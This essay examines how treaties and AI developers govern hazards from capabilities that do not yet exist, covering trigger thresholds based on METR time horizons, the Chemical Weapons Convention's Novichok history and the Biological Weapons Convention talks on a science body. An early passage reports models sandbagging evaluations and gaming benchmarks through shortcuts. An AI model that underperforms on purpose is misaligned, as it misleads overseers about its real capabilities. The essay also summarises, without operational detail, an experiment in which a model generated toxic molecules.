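# Governing hazards from capabilities that do not yet exist

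## Why a capability that does not exist is hard to regulate

Some laws, treaties and company policies deal with dangers that nobody can yet bring about. The Chemical Weapons Convention, under which most states have given up chemical weapons, covers poisons that no chemist has made. Since 2023 several frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, have published promises about what they will do once a model can, for instance, help an amateur make a biological weapon. A few governments have begun to write parts of those promises into law. The people who draft such rules all face the difficulty of describing, and then watching for, something they cannot examine.

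The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, defines a hazard as any event or activity with the potential to cause harm. A capability is a task or function that a person or an AI system can perform, together with how well they perform it under given conditions. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. If a chatbot can talk an untrained person through making a nerve agent, the capability is the competent instruction, and the hazard is somebody's use of it to make and release the agent. The risk also depends on how many people would want to try, whether they could buy the ingredients, whether the company blocks such conversations, and how many people would die. A rule about capabilities therefore addresses one factor in risk, the one that regulators hope to detect early.

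Safety regulators usually rely on product tests and accident records. A medicines agency can have a drug tested on animals and then on volunteers, and an aviation authority has decades of crash reports. Nobody can test a model that no company has trained. There is no accident record either, and for the worst hazards the first accident would be the disaster that the rule is meant to prevent. The remaining evidence about risks from future capabilities is indirect. According to Bengio and colleagues, it comes from modelling exercises, controlled laboratory studies and theory.

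Regulators also lack an agreed test for the capability, and this problem can remain after a model with the capability exists. A test has to distinguish dangerous models from harmless ones. To show that it does, researchers need models they already know to be dangerous, and they have none before the capability exists.

Direct testing also has a drawback, because finding out whether a model can help with weapons development may require asking it to. Testers therefore often use substitutes such as multiple-choice questions, and the results can overstate or understate a model's ability. Bengio and colleagues describe models that reach right answers through shortcuts, which inflates their scores, and experiments in which models performed below their real ability, which researchers call sandbagging. They also cite a study of language models tuned to sound warm. The tuned models made errors such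 as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice 10 to 30 percentage points more often, yet they scored about as well on standard benchmarks as the more reliable models.

### The Collingridge dilemma and the evidence dilemma

The technology policy researcher David Collingridge described the general form of this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Collingridge reasoned that to avoid a technology's harms, people must know the harms are coming and still be able to change the technology. These two conditions rarely hold at the same time. In Collingridge's words, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted by Evgeny Morozov in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?*, 2012). By the time the need is plain, change has become slow and expensive.

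*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains that young technologies are still changing and that their effects become evident only as people deploy them, scale them up and build them into social and economic life. Even careful early observers can therefore miss those effects, and the process that reveals them also makes the technology hard to control.

AI offers clear examples of why late control is difficult. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, cannot recall them. When hospitals, banks and schools all rely on the same few models, repairing one can disrupt a great deal of other work, as Bengio and colleagues point out. Collingridge's view that early control is comparatively easy is doubtful for frontier AI. A firm that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival, and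 governments increasingly treat AI as a matter of economic and strategic importance. Even a rule about a capability nobody has reached can meet strong resistance, because the companies it would bind may be spending heavily to reach it.

Bengio and colleagues call the policymaker's side of the problem the evidence dilemma. A government that acts early may entrench an ineffective or harmful measure, but if it waits for conclusive evidence, it may leave people exposed. This dilemma differs from Collingridge's mostly in the role of pace. Collingridge's would hold even for a technology that took fifty years to develop, whereas the evidence dilemma is acute because the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while a major law usually takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect.

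Rules based on training compute show how an early measure can become outdated. Some governments decided which models needed extra scrutiny based on the amount of computing power used to train them. Developers then greatly improved models by letting them compute for longer while answering a question, which adds nothing to the training total. As a result, the unchanged threshold became a worse guide to what a model could do.

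### What a conditional rule contains

One way around the dilemma is for rule-makers to decide in advance what they will do if a certain finding comes in. Nobody has to act until then. When AI companies make promises of this form, they are called if-then commitments, but the form is much older than AI.

A town on a river might have a rule to clear its low streets when a gauge upstream reads four metres. Even this simple rule has several parts. The feared event is the flood. The indicator is the water level upstream, which people can measure now and treat as a sign of what they cannot measure yet. The test is reading the gauge, and it matters how often somebody does it. The trigger is a reading of four metres, the finding that sets off the response, and the response is to clear the streets. Four metres is below the upstream level at which the streets would flood, and the difference is the safety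 margin. Somebody, perhaps the mayor, has the authority to decide that the reading counts.

With an AI model, the feared hazard is a capability, such as enough skill to guide a novice towards a biological weapon. The indicator may be the model's score on a set of laboratory questions, and the test may be to ask it those questions before each release or every few months. The response is a set of safeguards, such as blocking dangerous answers, limiting access or protecting the model's weights from theft. A capability threshold is the level of ability, described in advance, at which stricter safeguards should apply. Bengio and colleagues found that companies' plans differ in how often they test and in how large a buffer they leave between the test results and the threshold. They also found no established way for anyone to check a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable before the model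 is released.

The town has one large advantage over an AI company because it has flooded before. Old marks on the walls show what height of water does damage, and years of readings show how long a flood crest takes to travel downstream.

A conditional rule can fail through a false alarm, when the response starts although the capability is absent, or through a miss, when the capability is present but the response does not start. Lowering the trigger reduces misses but increases false alarms. A miss may lead to deaths, while a false alarm may lose a company some sales and deprive its users of a useful product. This is a reason to set triggers low, but not always very low, because false alarms are hard to recognise even afterwards. If a company adds safeguards to a model and no attack follows, the safeguards may have worked, or there may have been nothing to stop. Experience alone will therefore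 not easily show that a trigger is too low, and a company that pays for needless safeguards year after year has a growing reason to abandon the rule.

A trigger can also be correct and late. For the people harmed, that is the same as a miss.

### How early the trigger has to be

Warning time is the time between the moment the indicator crosses the trigger and the moment the hazard is real. Response time is the time that people need to test, decide and put safeguards in place. Because tests happen at intervals, the crossing may come the day after a test, and then nobody will notice until the next one. So the rule works only if

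interval between tests + response time < warning time.

Several AI indicators grow by repeated doubling, which makes the sum easy. Suppose that an indicator doubles every *d* months, that the dangerous level is *D*, and that the rule-makers put the trigger at *T*. Getting from *T* to *D* takes log₂(*D*/*T*) doublings, so the warning time is *d* × log₂(*D*/*T*) months. Call the total delay, tests included, *L* months. If the safeguards are to arrive by the time the indicator reaches *D*, then

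*T* ≤ *D* × 2^(−*L*/*d*).

The best-known indicator of this kind is the time horizon, published by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. It measures how long a task takes a skilled person when a model has a 50% chance of completing it. The tasks are mostly in software. In 2025 METR estimated that the longest horizon of any model had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and METR (2026) got the same long-run figure after enlarging its set of tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (November 2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

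If a company tests every three months and needs six more to decide and to get its safeguards running, *L* is 9 months. If the indicator doubles every seven months, the trigger must be at or below 2^(−9/7) of the dangerous level, or about 41%. If it doubles every 3.6 months, the same delay covers two and a half doublings, and the trigger must be at or below about 18%. METR's other estimates of the doubling time give different thresholds.

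| Doubling time | Source of the estimate | Highest workable trigger with a nine-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | METR, 2019 to 2025 | 41% of the dangerous level |
| 131 days (4.3 months) | METR, models since 2023 | 23% |
| 3.6 months | Kinniment and colleagues, November 2026 | 18% |
| 89 days (2.9 months) | METR, models since 2024 | 12% |

If the doubling time fell to 3.6 months, a company that kept its trigger at 41% would have less than five months of warning. Its safeguards would arrive more than four months late, when the indicator was already at more than twice the dangerous level. The company could keep the same trigger if it cut the total delay from nine months to about four and a half, because the required trigger depends only on the ratio of delay to doubling time.

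The doubling times themselves are fairly robust. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take over each task, and found that doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation. In the nine-month example, a 10% change either way in a 3.6-month doubling time would put the trigger between about 15% and 21% of the dangerous level. The choice of tasks matters more. When METR went from 170 tasks to 228, its doubling time for the period since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, on a largely overlapping set of models. That revision alone would lower the trigger in the same example from 32% to 23%.

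A particular model's position on the scale is much less certain. ErnestScribbler calculated that a systematic error in the human times, no larger than the ordinary variation between people, would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If a model's true horizon is 2.3 times the measured one, then at 3.6 months per doubling, more than four months of warning are already gone. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a starker case from METR, where Cotra works. METR estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The model was near the upper limit of what METR's tasks could measure, and few of the tasks were long enough to give a precise estimate. At 3.6 months per doubling, the interval spans thirteen months of progress, which is longer than the entire delay in the example.

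Progress also comes in jumps, because companies release models one at a time. Opus 4.6's predecessor could manage tasks of about five hours. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months later and could manage tasks more than twice as long. The companies' internal models may be further ahead, so a rule based on public models may start with some of its warning time already gone.

A doubling of an AI system's time horizon does not always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks of 2 minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rises fairly steadily with each doubling of task length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A doubling time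 measured on one part of the scale may not hold on another.

A more serious worry is that the indicator may not track the capability. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons inferred from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about work inside the two companies. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam converted the benchmark figures from another index, so they are not direct METR measurements and the exact ratios deserve some caution. But a 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If the danger lies in what models can do in real research, rule-makers who treat the benchmark as a measure of that could act a year and a half too soon, even at 3.6 months per doubling.

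This arithmetic requires knowing the dangerous level, which usually nobody does. METR's scale doesn't specify a level at which skill with software becomes a hazard. Suppose, for illustration, that the dangerous level is 100 hours. With a nine-month delay and a doubling time of 3.6 months, the trigger should be about 18 hours. Kinniment and colleagues found that public models now reach up to 27 hours, so the response would already be overdue. If the dangerous level is 1,000 hours, the trigger should be about 177 hours, which models would reach in about ten months. Tests of today's models can measure their horizons but can't show which level is dangerous.

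Governments and companies have nonetheless found several ways to make rules. A ban by purpose forbids holding any material in order to do harm, including materials nobody has invented yet. Scientific review relies on horizon scanning, in which experts regularly search new research for developments that could matter to a treaty. A ban in advance lets states or scientists rule out one capability while few people have a stake in it. A conditional threshold lets development continue until a test finds the feared ability, or can no longer rule it out, and then requires safeguards. Others would limit a measurable stand-in, a number that developers can already calculate, such as how well a model predicts text, in the hope that it rises along with the dangers nobody can measure.

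## The Chemical Weapons Convention: a ban by purpose and a board that watches the science

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 came into force in April 1997. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, implements it. The drafters banned chemicals according to the purpose for which people hold them, because a weapons programme could have evaded a ban on listed poisons by finding one that was not on the list.

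Article II of the Convention defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes, regardless of its origin or how it is made. Under a rule called the general purpose criterion, all toxic chemicals and their precursors are chemical weapons unless the holder intends them for a permitted purpose and their types and quantities fit that purpose. The permitted purposes are peaceful work such as industry, farming, research and medicine; protection against chemical weapons; military uses that do not rely on toxicity as a method of warfare; and law enforcement, including riot control.

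A waterworks, for example, may keep tonnes of chlorine to disinfect drinking water, but the same chlorine is a chemical weapon if an army fills shells with it. The condition about quantities guards against implausible excuses. A defence laboratory can plausibly claim to need a few grams of nerve agent to test gas masks, but not several tonnes. And if a chemist invents a new poison next year to kill people, it will be a banned weapon even before any government knows about it. This part of the treaty has no trigger and doesn't depend on forecasts of what chemists will discover.

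### Why inspectors still need lists

An official at a port or a chemical plant can check what is in a drum, but not what its owner means to do with it, so the treaty has an annex with three lists of chemicals, called the Schedules. States must declare certain work with the listed chemicals, and the OPCW inspects the sites. Kelle (2022), in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, explains that Schedule 1 holds the most toxic chemicals that states are known to have developed, produced, stockpiled or used for warfare, along with key ingredients from the last stage of making them. Some entries name a single chemical, while others describe a whole family of related molecules, and a few of the families have no upper limit on their size.

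Article II mentions the Schedules only as lists of chemicals selected for verification, so leaving a chemical off them does not make it legal to hold as a weapon. But it does affect what inspectors can find. The OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board on Developments in Science and Technology* (2012) said that inspection teams could not test for unlisted poisons on site and had to send samples to specialist laboratories. The Board called this a technical weakness in detecting the return of chemical weapons. In remarks also titled *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board on Developments in Science and Technology*, the Board's chairman, Mogl (2013), added that the OPCW's reference library had the same limit. If it held only listed chemicals, inspectors might miss others that could serve as weapons.

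So the ban was complete on the day it took effect, but verification covers what has already been identified and listed, and it depends on what states choose to declare. In August 2026, OPCW teams verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs in Syria from the former Assad government's undeclared chemical weapons, as reported in Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). The government had violated the ban all along, and inspectors had lacked an accurate account of its chemical weapons.

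### What the Scientific Advisory Board does

Member states review the treaty every five years, and it requires them to "take into account any relevant scientific and technological developments" (quoted in CWC Review Conference Report, *The Third CWC Review Conference*, 2013). The Scientific Advisory Board, a panel of scientists, exists to help them do so. It advises the OPCW's Director-General, who can pass the advice on to the member states. The Biological Weapons Convention has no such board.

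The Board scans the horizon mostly through meetings and reading. At one session in 2024, according to the OPCW (2024), outside speakers gave seven briefings on subjects including persistent nerve agents, machine learning, drones and laboratory automation. For questions that need more time, the Director-General sets up a temporary working group with outside specialists. The OPCW's *Chemical Forensics* (2026) presents one such group's two years of work on methods for investigating chemical evidence. Before each review conference, the Board combines the material in a report. For the 2012 report, it drew on its earlier reviews, a workshop in Switzerland, its working groups, the published literature and its members' own knowledge.

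The Board's advice has no automatic effect. In 1998 a majority of its members recommended that states treat listed chemicals and their salts alike. Some Schedule entries mentioned salts and some did not, and the Board saw no scientific reason for the difference. Meetings of government experts in 2000 and 2004 did not support the recommendation, although the 2003 review conference encouraged the Executive Council, the smaller body of states that oversees the OPCW between conferences, to put the question on its list of outstanding issues. In 2012, with the question still open after fourteen years, the Board made the same recommendation again. A politically awkward question was unlikely to be settled faster than this small technical one.

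### The Novichok agents

The Board already faced that awkward case. Novichok, Russian for "newcomer", is the common name for a group of nerve agents that the Soviet Union allegedly developed in secret. The Russian state news agency TASS, citing Russia's Defence Ministry, traces the word's wider use to a 1995 American report, which gave the name but no data. A handbook in 2007 and a memoir in 2008 by Vil Mirzayanov, a former Soviet scientist, gave more detail. Mirzayanov wrote that the agents were highly toxic, and some of them did not appear in the Schedules.

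The Board took up the matter in 2011. In its October 2012 report, it wrote that it had "insufficient peer reviewed scientific information" to make a technical assessment. It explained that nobody had verified the agents' existence or properties in reviewed literature, so it could not comment further. Yet elsewhere in the same report, the Board traced the origin of these "newer" agents to old pesticide research, as though there were little doubt that they existed.

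In March 2013, just before the review conference, Mogl told member states that the Board had made no specific recommendation to change the Schedules, although some observers had proposed it. Mogl pointed out that the treaty's definition already covered every chemical that might be added. But the Board did recommend preparing for a case in which there was evidence of a chemical attack but no listed chemical could be found.

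That case came five years later, on 4 March 2018, when somebody poisoned Sergey Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. Britain told the Executive Council that Russia was very probably involved, which Russia denied. OPCW teams took their own samples, and independent laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical, but the OPCW's summary did not use the word Novichok. According to the Los Angeles Times (2018), Britain's representative said that the OPCW had confirmed a Novichok, and Russia's ambassador replied that the treaty "simply does not contain such a concept". The ambassador was right that the treaty did not contain the word. At the end of June, the same chemical poisoned people in nearby Amesbury, one of whom died.

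In May 2018 the Director-General asked the Board for advice and the member states for information. Kelle found that only Russia publicly acknowledged answering. Russia sent published papers and patents that it had already cited to suggest that Western countries might have invented the agents. In July the Board recommended that states consider changing the Schedules and urged them to share what they knew without helping anyone make the agents.

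Several states had called for a change in April and asked the OPCW's staff to prepare it, but only a member state can start the procedure, by making a formal request. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands made one in October 2018, and Russia followed with a rival set of proposals in November. The Executive Council approved the three countries' proposal in January 2019 and voted down Russia's in February. States then had 90 days to object. Russia objected to the approval and Burundi to the rejection, which sent both proposals to the full conference of member states. Russia dropped one contested group of chemicals, and in November 2019 the conference adopted the rest by consensus. The changes, the first to the Schedules, took effect in June 2020.

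The American, Canadian and Dutch proposal was deliberately broad. By Kelle's count, its families cover about 300 billion possible molecules, even excluding several kinds of variation. About two months after the new lists took effect, somebody poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with an unlisted nerve agent of the same general type. Kelle concludes that no list, however long and sophisticated, will ever be complete.

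### What failed

The ban's wording made it illegal to use a nerve agent to kill a person in Salisbury in 2018, whether or not the agent was listed in Schedule 1, and the same was true of the poison used on Navalny.

The scanning worked in part. The Board noticed the agents seven years before the attack and rightly advised preparing for an unlisted poison. But its standard of evidence was a problem, because scientists rarely publish reviewed papers on a weapon that a state is keeping secret. A board that waits for such papers will usually wait until the weapon is no longer secret. Kelle notes that new experimental papers on the agents appeared after 2018. Any government with better evidence than the open literature could have given it to the Board, but had good reason to hesitate, since details sufficient for a listing might also have helped other weapon-makers.

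Mostly, though, the states were unwilling to act. Despite earlier signs, none put the agents on the OPCW's agenda until after the Salisbury poisoning. The amendment then took 20 months from formal request to entry into force. If a state had made the request when Mirzayanov's memoir appeared, and the procedure had taken as long, the new lists would have been in force by 2010 and the laboratories would have had years to collect reference data before the poisoning.

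An earlier listing would have helped less than those dates suggest. A government hiding such agents would be unlikely to have declared them because a list had changed, and the laboratories identified the Salisbury poison within weeks without a listing. An amendment in 2010 would have settled whether the treaty recognised these agents and better prepared hospitals and laboratories, but it probably would not have stopped the attack. The Navalny case supports this. Russia first proposed a visit by an OPCW team, which never took place. In October 2021 Britain and 44 other states formally asked Russia for explanations, but the documents they received did not address their questions. The treaty also lets one state demand that the OPCW inspect another, which is called a challenge inspection, but no state had requested one by the time Kelle wrote in 2022.

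### A model that proposes poisons

Navalny's poison was a single unlisted molecule, but an AI model can propose thousands of candidate poisons. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and three colleagues published an experiment in which they set a commercial drug-discovery model to propose toxic molecules instead of useful ones. It generated tens of thousands of molecules that it predicted to be highly toxic, some of them related to known chemical weapons. The OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the report of a working group under the Board, cites the experiment as a sign that such models can reduce the expertise people need to search for dangerous chemicals.

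The researchers made none of the molecules, so nobody knows how many would be as poisonous as the model predicted, or how many a chemist could make at all. The Board's 2012 report considered an earlier, similar fear. Drug companies had by then screened millions of compounds, and some observers feared that the databases held the next nerve agents. The Board thought the databases posed no greater risk than the much smaller collections of earlier decades, because nearly all the data came from test tubes and might not reflect toxicity in a living body. That objection applies with more force to computer predictions, which are weaker evidence than test-tube results. The Board also repeated its 2003 view that turning a new poison into a weapon would take a major covert programme.

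The experiment changed less for the treaty than its reputation implies, because the general purpose criterion already covered every molecule on the model's list. The Schedules could never have listed every possible poison, as the family of 300 billion molecules shows. The skill and equipment to make poisons were always scarcer than ideas for them, so the harder question is whether AI is starting to supply that skill.

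### The working group on AI

The Board had been following computing in chemistry for more than a decade. It gave AI a section in its 2018 report, held a two-day workshop on it in 2022, and in 2023 advised the OPCW to monitor it closely. On the Board's recommendation, the Director-General set up a temporary working group on AI, which started on 1 January 2025 (OPCW, 2025). The group had a year to work and published its report in March 2026.

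Its 15 members came from 14 countries. They included members of the Board and people from universities and the technology and chemical industries. They divided into four subgroups to cover six technical areas, from planning the synthesis of a chemical to training inspectors. In each area they asked what had become possible, what obstacles remained, and what outside factors might speed or slow progress. They also asked which warning signs might reveal misuse, how AI might affect inspections, and which AI tools the OPCW could already use. The full group met three times, held video calls every two weeks for most of the year and heard 26 presentations, half of them from invited experts. It reached its findings by consensus.

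The OPCW group's most important findings concern skill. The group wrote that making a nerve agent illegally has been difficult partly because it takes know-how that chemists gain only through experience, such as what to do when a reaction goes wrong. Makers also need ingredients, equipment and suppliers. Software can now do some of the planning, and two kinds of automated laboratory can do some of the rest. In a cloud laboratory, customers send instructions over the internet and machines at the provider's site carry them out. The group cited a 2025 study by RAND, an American research institute, that identified 15 organisations offering such services. In a self-driving laboratory, software also chooses the next experiment based on the last result.

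If these tools are combined, a customer could in principle design a complex molecule and have it made without handling any ingredients or equipment. This matters for verification because authorities have long looked for weapons programmes by watching who buys what. The group warned that purchases may give only a partial picture in future, and that signs of misuse may appear in records of what users ask design programs and remote laboratories to do. Some design tools are open to the public with no check on who uses them. The group also noted that automated laboratories were still mostly in advanced research settings, and cited a review's assessment that their security problems were manageable with early action.

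The group made 16 recommendations. Half concern the OPCW's own use of AI, for instance to process declarations, identify chemicals from instrument readings, or train inspectors in simulations. One of these addresses the gap that the Novichok case exposed. The group estimated that thousands of close relatives of known chemical weapons might be similarly lethal yet fall outside current controls. It proposed that the OPCW use AI to map them, and to look for ways of making known agents from unlisted ingredients, before anyone else does. The group also recommended that the OPCW keep a register of companies that sell synthesis-planning tools, draw up a list of warning signs with member states, and follow automated laboratories closely, through practical exercises as well as reading.

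### Leaving out the speculative

The group focused on developments directly relevant to the OPCW and its members "rather than on speculative or long-term technological possibilities". It also concluded that AI was changing too fast for any single, time-limited assessment to remain sufficient.

There are good arguments for the restriction. The ban already covers future poisons, so a scientific review doesn't have to predict them to keep the law complete. Fifteen people from 14 countries can more easily agree on what a cloud laboratory does today than on what one might do in 2035, and states that distrust each other could easily dismiss a forecast. The Board's caution about earlier technologies also looks reasonable. In 2012 it noted that very small chemical reactors, which some observers had expected to make secret production much easier, were entering industry more slowly than predicted.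 Money is also a constraint, and an organisation with uncertain support has reason to spend first on existing problems. Koblentz (2026), in *Chemical Security Is National Security*, reported that the United States had halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons.

The main objection is that the process is slow. About 20 months passed between the Board's recommendation in mid-2024 and the group's report, and the Novichok amendment took 20 months from formal request to entry into force. If a new kind of laboratory called for a change in the Schedules, review and amendment together would take more than three years, even if a state made the request immediately. In 40 months, METR's time horizon for software tasks would double almost six times, even at its slow long-run rate. Chemistry may well move more slowly, since reactions and deliveries take time, but a review that looks only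 a year or two ahead cannot give enough warning when the procedure takes more than three.

The word "speculative" also doesn't distinguish a technology that is decades away from one that is close but unproven. The Novichoks were unproven in 2012, but the Board's silence about them did not make them less dangerous. Yet the Board had advised preparing for an unlisted poison, which it could do without deciding whether the Novichoks existed. The AI group could have treated automated laboratories the same way, by naming a result that would justify stricter checks without predicting when it would occur.

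For future monitoring, the group suggested periodic assessments by OPCW staff, expert meetings, new groups under the Board, or some mixture of these, but set no timetable. AI companies have chemical and biological capability thresholds that trigger further action, but none of the 16 recommendations sets one for states or laboratories. If one of the proposed exercises showed an untrained person using a remote laboratory to make a harmless compound that normally takes an expert, the OPCW would have learned something important, but its members would still have to begin negotiating a response.

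## The Biological Weapons Convention: a broad ban with no scientific body

The Biological Weapons Convention, two decades older than the chemical treaty, opened for signature in 1972, came into force in 1975 and now has 189 member states. Article I forbids them to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire microbes, other biological agents or toxins, "whatever their origin or method of production", unless the types and quantities fit a protective, medical or other peaceful purpose. It also forbids weapons and equipment designed to deliver such agents or toxins.

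The Biological Weapons Convention also uses the general purpose criterion, but without lists of agents. Richard Guthrie points out in CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) that the prohibitions cover pathogens and toxins nobody has discovered yet.

The treaty has no inspectorate and no standing scientific board, only a small support office in Geneva that organises meetings and collects declarations. Nuclear and chemical inspectors can compare how much material enters a plant with how much leaves it. CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025) explains that this is hard to do with living organisms, because they multiply and die. Member states are instead supposed to submit yearly declarations about relevant laboratories and activities. In 2024, 113 did, but the declarations are not detailed enough to show whether a state is complying with the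 treaty.

### Science review every five years

Article XII provides for conferences to review how the treaty is working and requires them to take into account "any new scientific and technological developments". States hold these conferences about every five years. The last three were in 2011, 2016 and 2022, and the next is due in 2027.

Scientists published the CRISPR method of editing genes in 2012, a year after one review conference, and the next did not meet until 2016. That conference could not agree on a programme of work and left the task to an annual meeting in 2017. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, while the most recent conference was in session. The 2027 conference will therefore be the first with a real chance to consider what such systems mean for biological weapons, more than four years after their public release. The wait between conferences alone can use up five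 years of warning time before any response begins.

States have held expert meetings between conferences, but the scientific input has been limited. In *Strengthening science and technology under the Biological Weapons Convention*, Forman, Stevance and Popovici (2025) found that only twelve states, and the Non-Aligned Movement as a bloc, submitted papers on science or scientific advice between the 2016 and 2022 conferences.

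### From the failed protocol to the 2022 decision

Governments have tried to build stronger institutions before. In 1993 a group of government experts identified 21 possible ways to check compliance, on site and remotely, and states then began negotiating a legally binding protocol to include such checks. In 2001 the United States said it could not accept the result. This stopped the negotiations, which required consensus, although several delegations wanted to continue. Governments have not examined the technical side of verification thoroughly since the 1993 study.

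The 2022 review conference broke the deadlock, partly by leaving out details. It decided to work towards a mechanism to review relevant science and advise member states, and gave a working group four years to recommend how. In the conference's last week, drafters removed more and more specifics to keep everyone's support, which left nearly all the hard questions to the working group.

Creating a scientific board also depends in part on settling an older dispute about trade. The same conference decided to develop a second mechanism, to help countries use biology for peaceful purposes, and neither is likely to pass without the other. Some importing countries want to be able to challenge refusals of export licences for biological equipment, while exporting countries insist on their right to refuse.

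### The Trieste trial

In February 2024, while diplomats negotiated, scientists tested the idea in a two-day exercise in Trieste, Italy, where 38 participants from 32 countries acted as though the advisory body existed. The InterAcademy Partnership, a network of about 150 science academies, ran the exercise with the US National Academies and used AI as the test topic. A preliminary online meeting had helped narrow the questions.

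The InterAcademy Partnership's *Science and Technology Advisory Mechanism for the Biological Weapons Convention*, which reports on the trial, notes that AI tools produce designs, and that turning a design into an organism or toxin still takes a laboratory, equipment and skilled people. The participants knew of no reported attempt to develop a biological weapon with AI. They considered AI-designed proteins immediately relevant to the treaty because somebody might use the same tools to design a toxin. They noted that protein design tools did not scale up to more complex systems such as viruses, but that some of AI's limits might loosen with time.

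In August 2026 Frederico Meyer, the Brazilian ambassador who chairs the working group, opened a session by citing recent reports of AI being used to design viruses not previously seen in nature. He warned that a gap could open between such capabilities and governments' ability to prevent their misuse. This was thirty months after Trieste, half the usual interval between review conferences. A new virus is not necessarily dangerous, since many viruses infect only bacteria, and the designers may have used a different kind of tool from those discussed in Trieste. Still, a diplomat who relied on the 2024 assessment would have been out of date well before the next conference.

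The organisers judged the trial a success. A scientist from the Pasteur Institute of Iran and another from an American national laboratory helped to run it, and the participants endorsed a common report. But the trial was easier than the work of a real advisory body, because the organisers chose whom to invite, remarks were off the record, and the group did not try to make recommendations. A real body would probably meet the most resistance when it made recommendations.

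### A small panel, an open group or both

States began with two competing designs for a scientific body. A small panel of selected experts could write a focused report, but most of the 189 member states would have no national on it and would have to trust other countries' scientists. An open-ended group would admit experts from every state that wanted to take part, but it could easily become too large to draft anything and start to resemble another diplomatic meeting.

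Most delegations now accept a hybrid design, which the Trieste trial was meant to simulate. Forman and colleagues describe a Review Group, open to scientists from all member states, that would gather and discuss material, and a Reporting Committee of up to 25 people that would turn this material into a report with recommendations. Temporary working groups would bring in outside specialists on particular subjects.

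Delegations have long agreed that the experts should serve as individuals. Forman and colleagues argue that independence makes advice credible, and that governments are more likely to take notice of credible advice. A shared source of advice would also help countries with few scientists of their own. The obvious model is the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board. Its 25 members serve in a personal capacity, as speakers noted at an August 2026 event described by UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute.

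Few states object to independent advice in principle, but they have reservations about who would control the experts. If a committee member drops out, one option would let that person's government name a successor, which would make the expert look like the government's representative. Many delegations would rather have the mechanism's chair choose. Some have also asked who would penalise an expert for hiding a conflict of interest, and whether the government that nominated the expert should share the blame. Others worry that the mechanism would duplicate the work of bodies such as the World Health Organization.

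Some delegations want the experts' reports to require consensus. The argument for this is that a report acceptable to every state is harder for any of them to dismiss, but the requirement could also let one state block an unwelcome finding. Many of those asking for consensus have accepted that a report could set out the experts' differing views, and UNIDIR's speakers thought that recording dissent was often more useful.

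There is a reasonable argument for giving governments some influence, since a government may pay more attention to experts it helped to choose. This matters because the treaty takes effect through national laws, and Forman and colleagues acknowledge that international advisory bodies often have little access to national decision-makers. But if governments can also replace those experts at will, the committee will be least reliable on the most sensitive subjects, such as a weapons programme that one of those governments is hiding.

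Delegates' inexperience has slowed these arguments. Before the 2022 conference, several organisations taught diplomats how scientific advice works. CBW Events estimated that by February 2026 perhaps only a handful of the delegates present had received this teaching, because foreign ministries rotate their staff.

### More than 90% agreed

In late 2024, many states backed a plan to hold a special conference in 2025 and adopt both mechanisms early. Russia stopped the plan near the end of the December session by putting forward its own interpretation of the working group's mandate. Thirty-nine states submitted a paper with their interpretation, but a special conference would also have needed consensus.

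The working group then missed its target of finishing in 2025. According to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025), delegations had agreed on about half of the draft report by that December. By February 2026 they had agreed on about 75%, counting passages agreed only informally. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that Meyer announced on 18 August that 90.6% of the text had formal provisional agreement. By the end of that week, 93.5% had either formal provisional or informal agreement.

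These percentages are a poor indicator of how close the treaty is to having a scientific body. All the agreement is provisional, so no state has to stand by any part of the report unless states adopt the whole of it. On the first day of the August session, some delegations rejected wording in the formal meeting that they had accepted in informal talks. Meyer told everyone to go home and "think about if they want to be serious". The unsettled passages also concern the oldest disagreements.

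One of these is the selection of experts. Under a plan that gained support in February, states would nominate candidates, the mechanism's chair would draw up a list, and the review conference would approve it as a package. The plan is awkward because somebody would have to appoint the chair before the conference had created the mechanism. States also disagree about wording on geographical and gender balance. In August the United States was the only delegation that did not join a compromise.

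Delegations also disagreed about how often the experts should report. Some wanted a report every year, and others wanted only the five-yearly review conference to consider reports. On 19 August negotiators provisionally agreed that the Review Group would report to member states annually and that each review conference would receive a compilation of five years' work.

Annual reports will help much less if states can act on them only at the review conference every five years. Some states hold that only this conference can take decisions for the treaty, while others want the annual meeting of member states to have some of that power. In 2025 one participant asked why the same states should be trusted to decide wisely only once every five years. Since 2022 the annual meetings have done little beyond approving the next year's calendar, because Russia's objections to the role of observers have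 prevented states from adopting rules of procedure.

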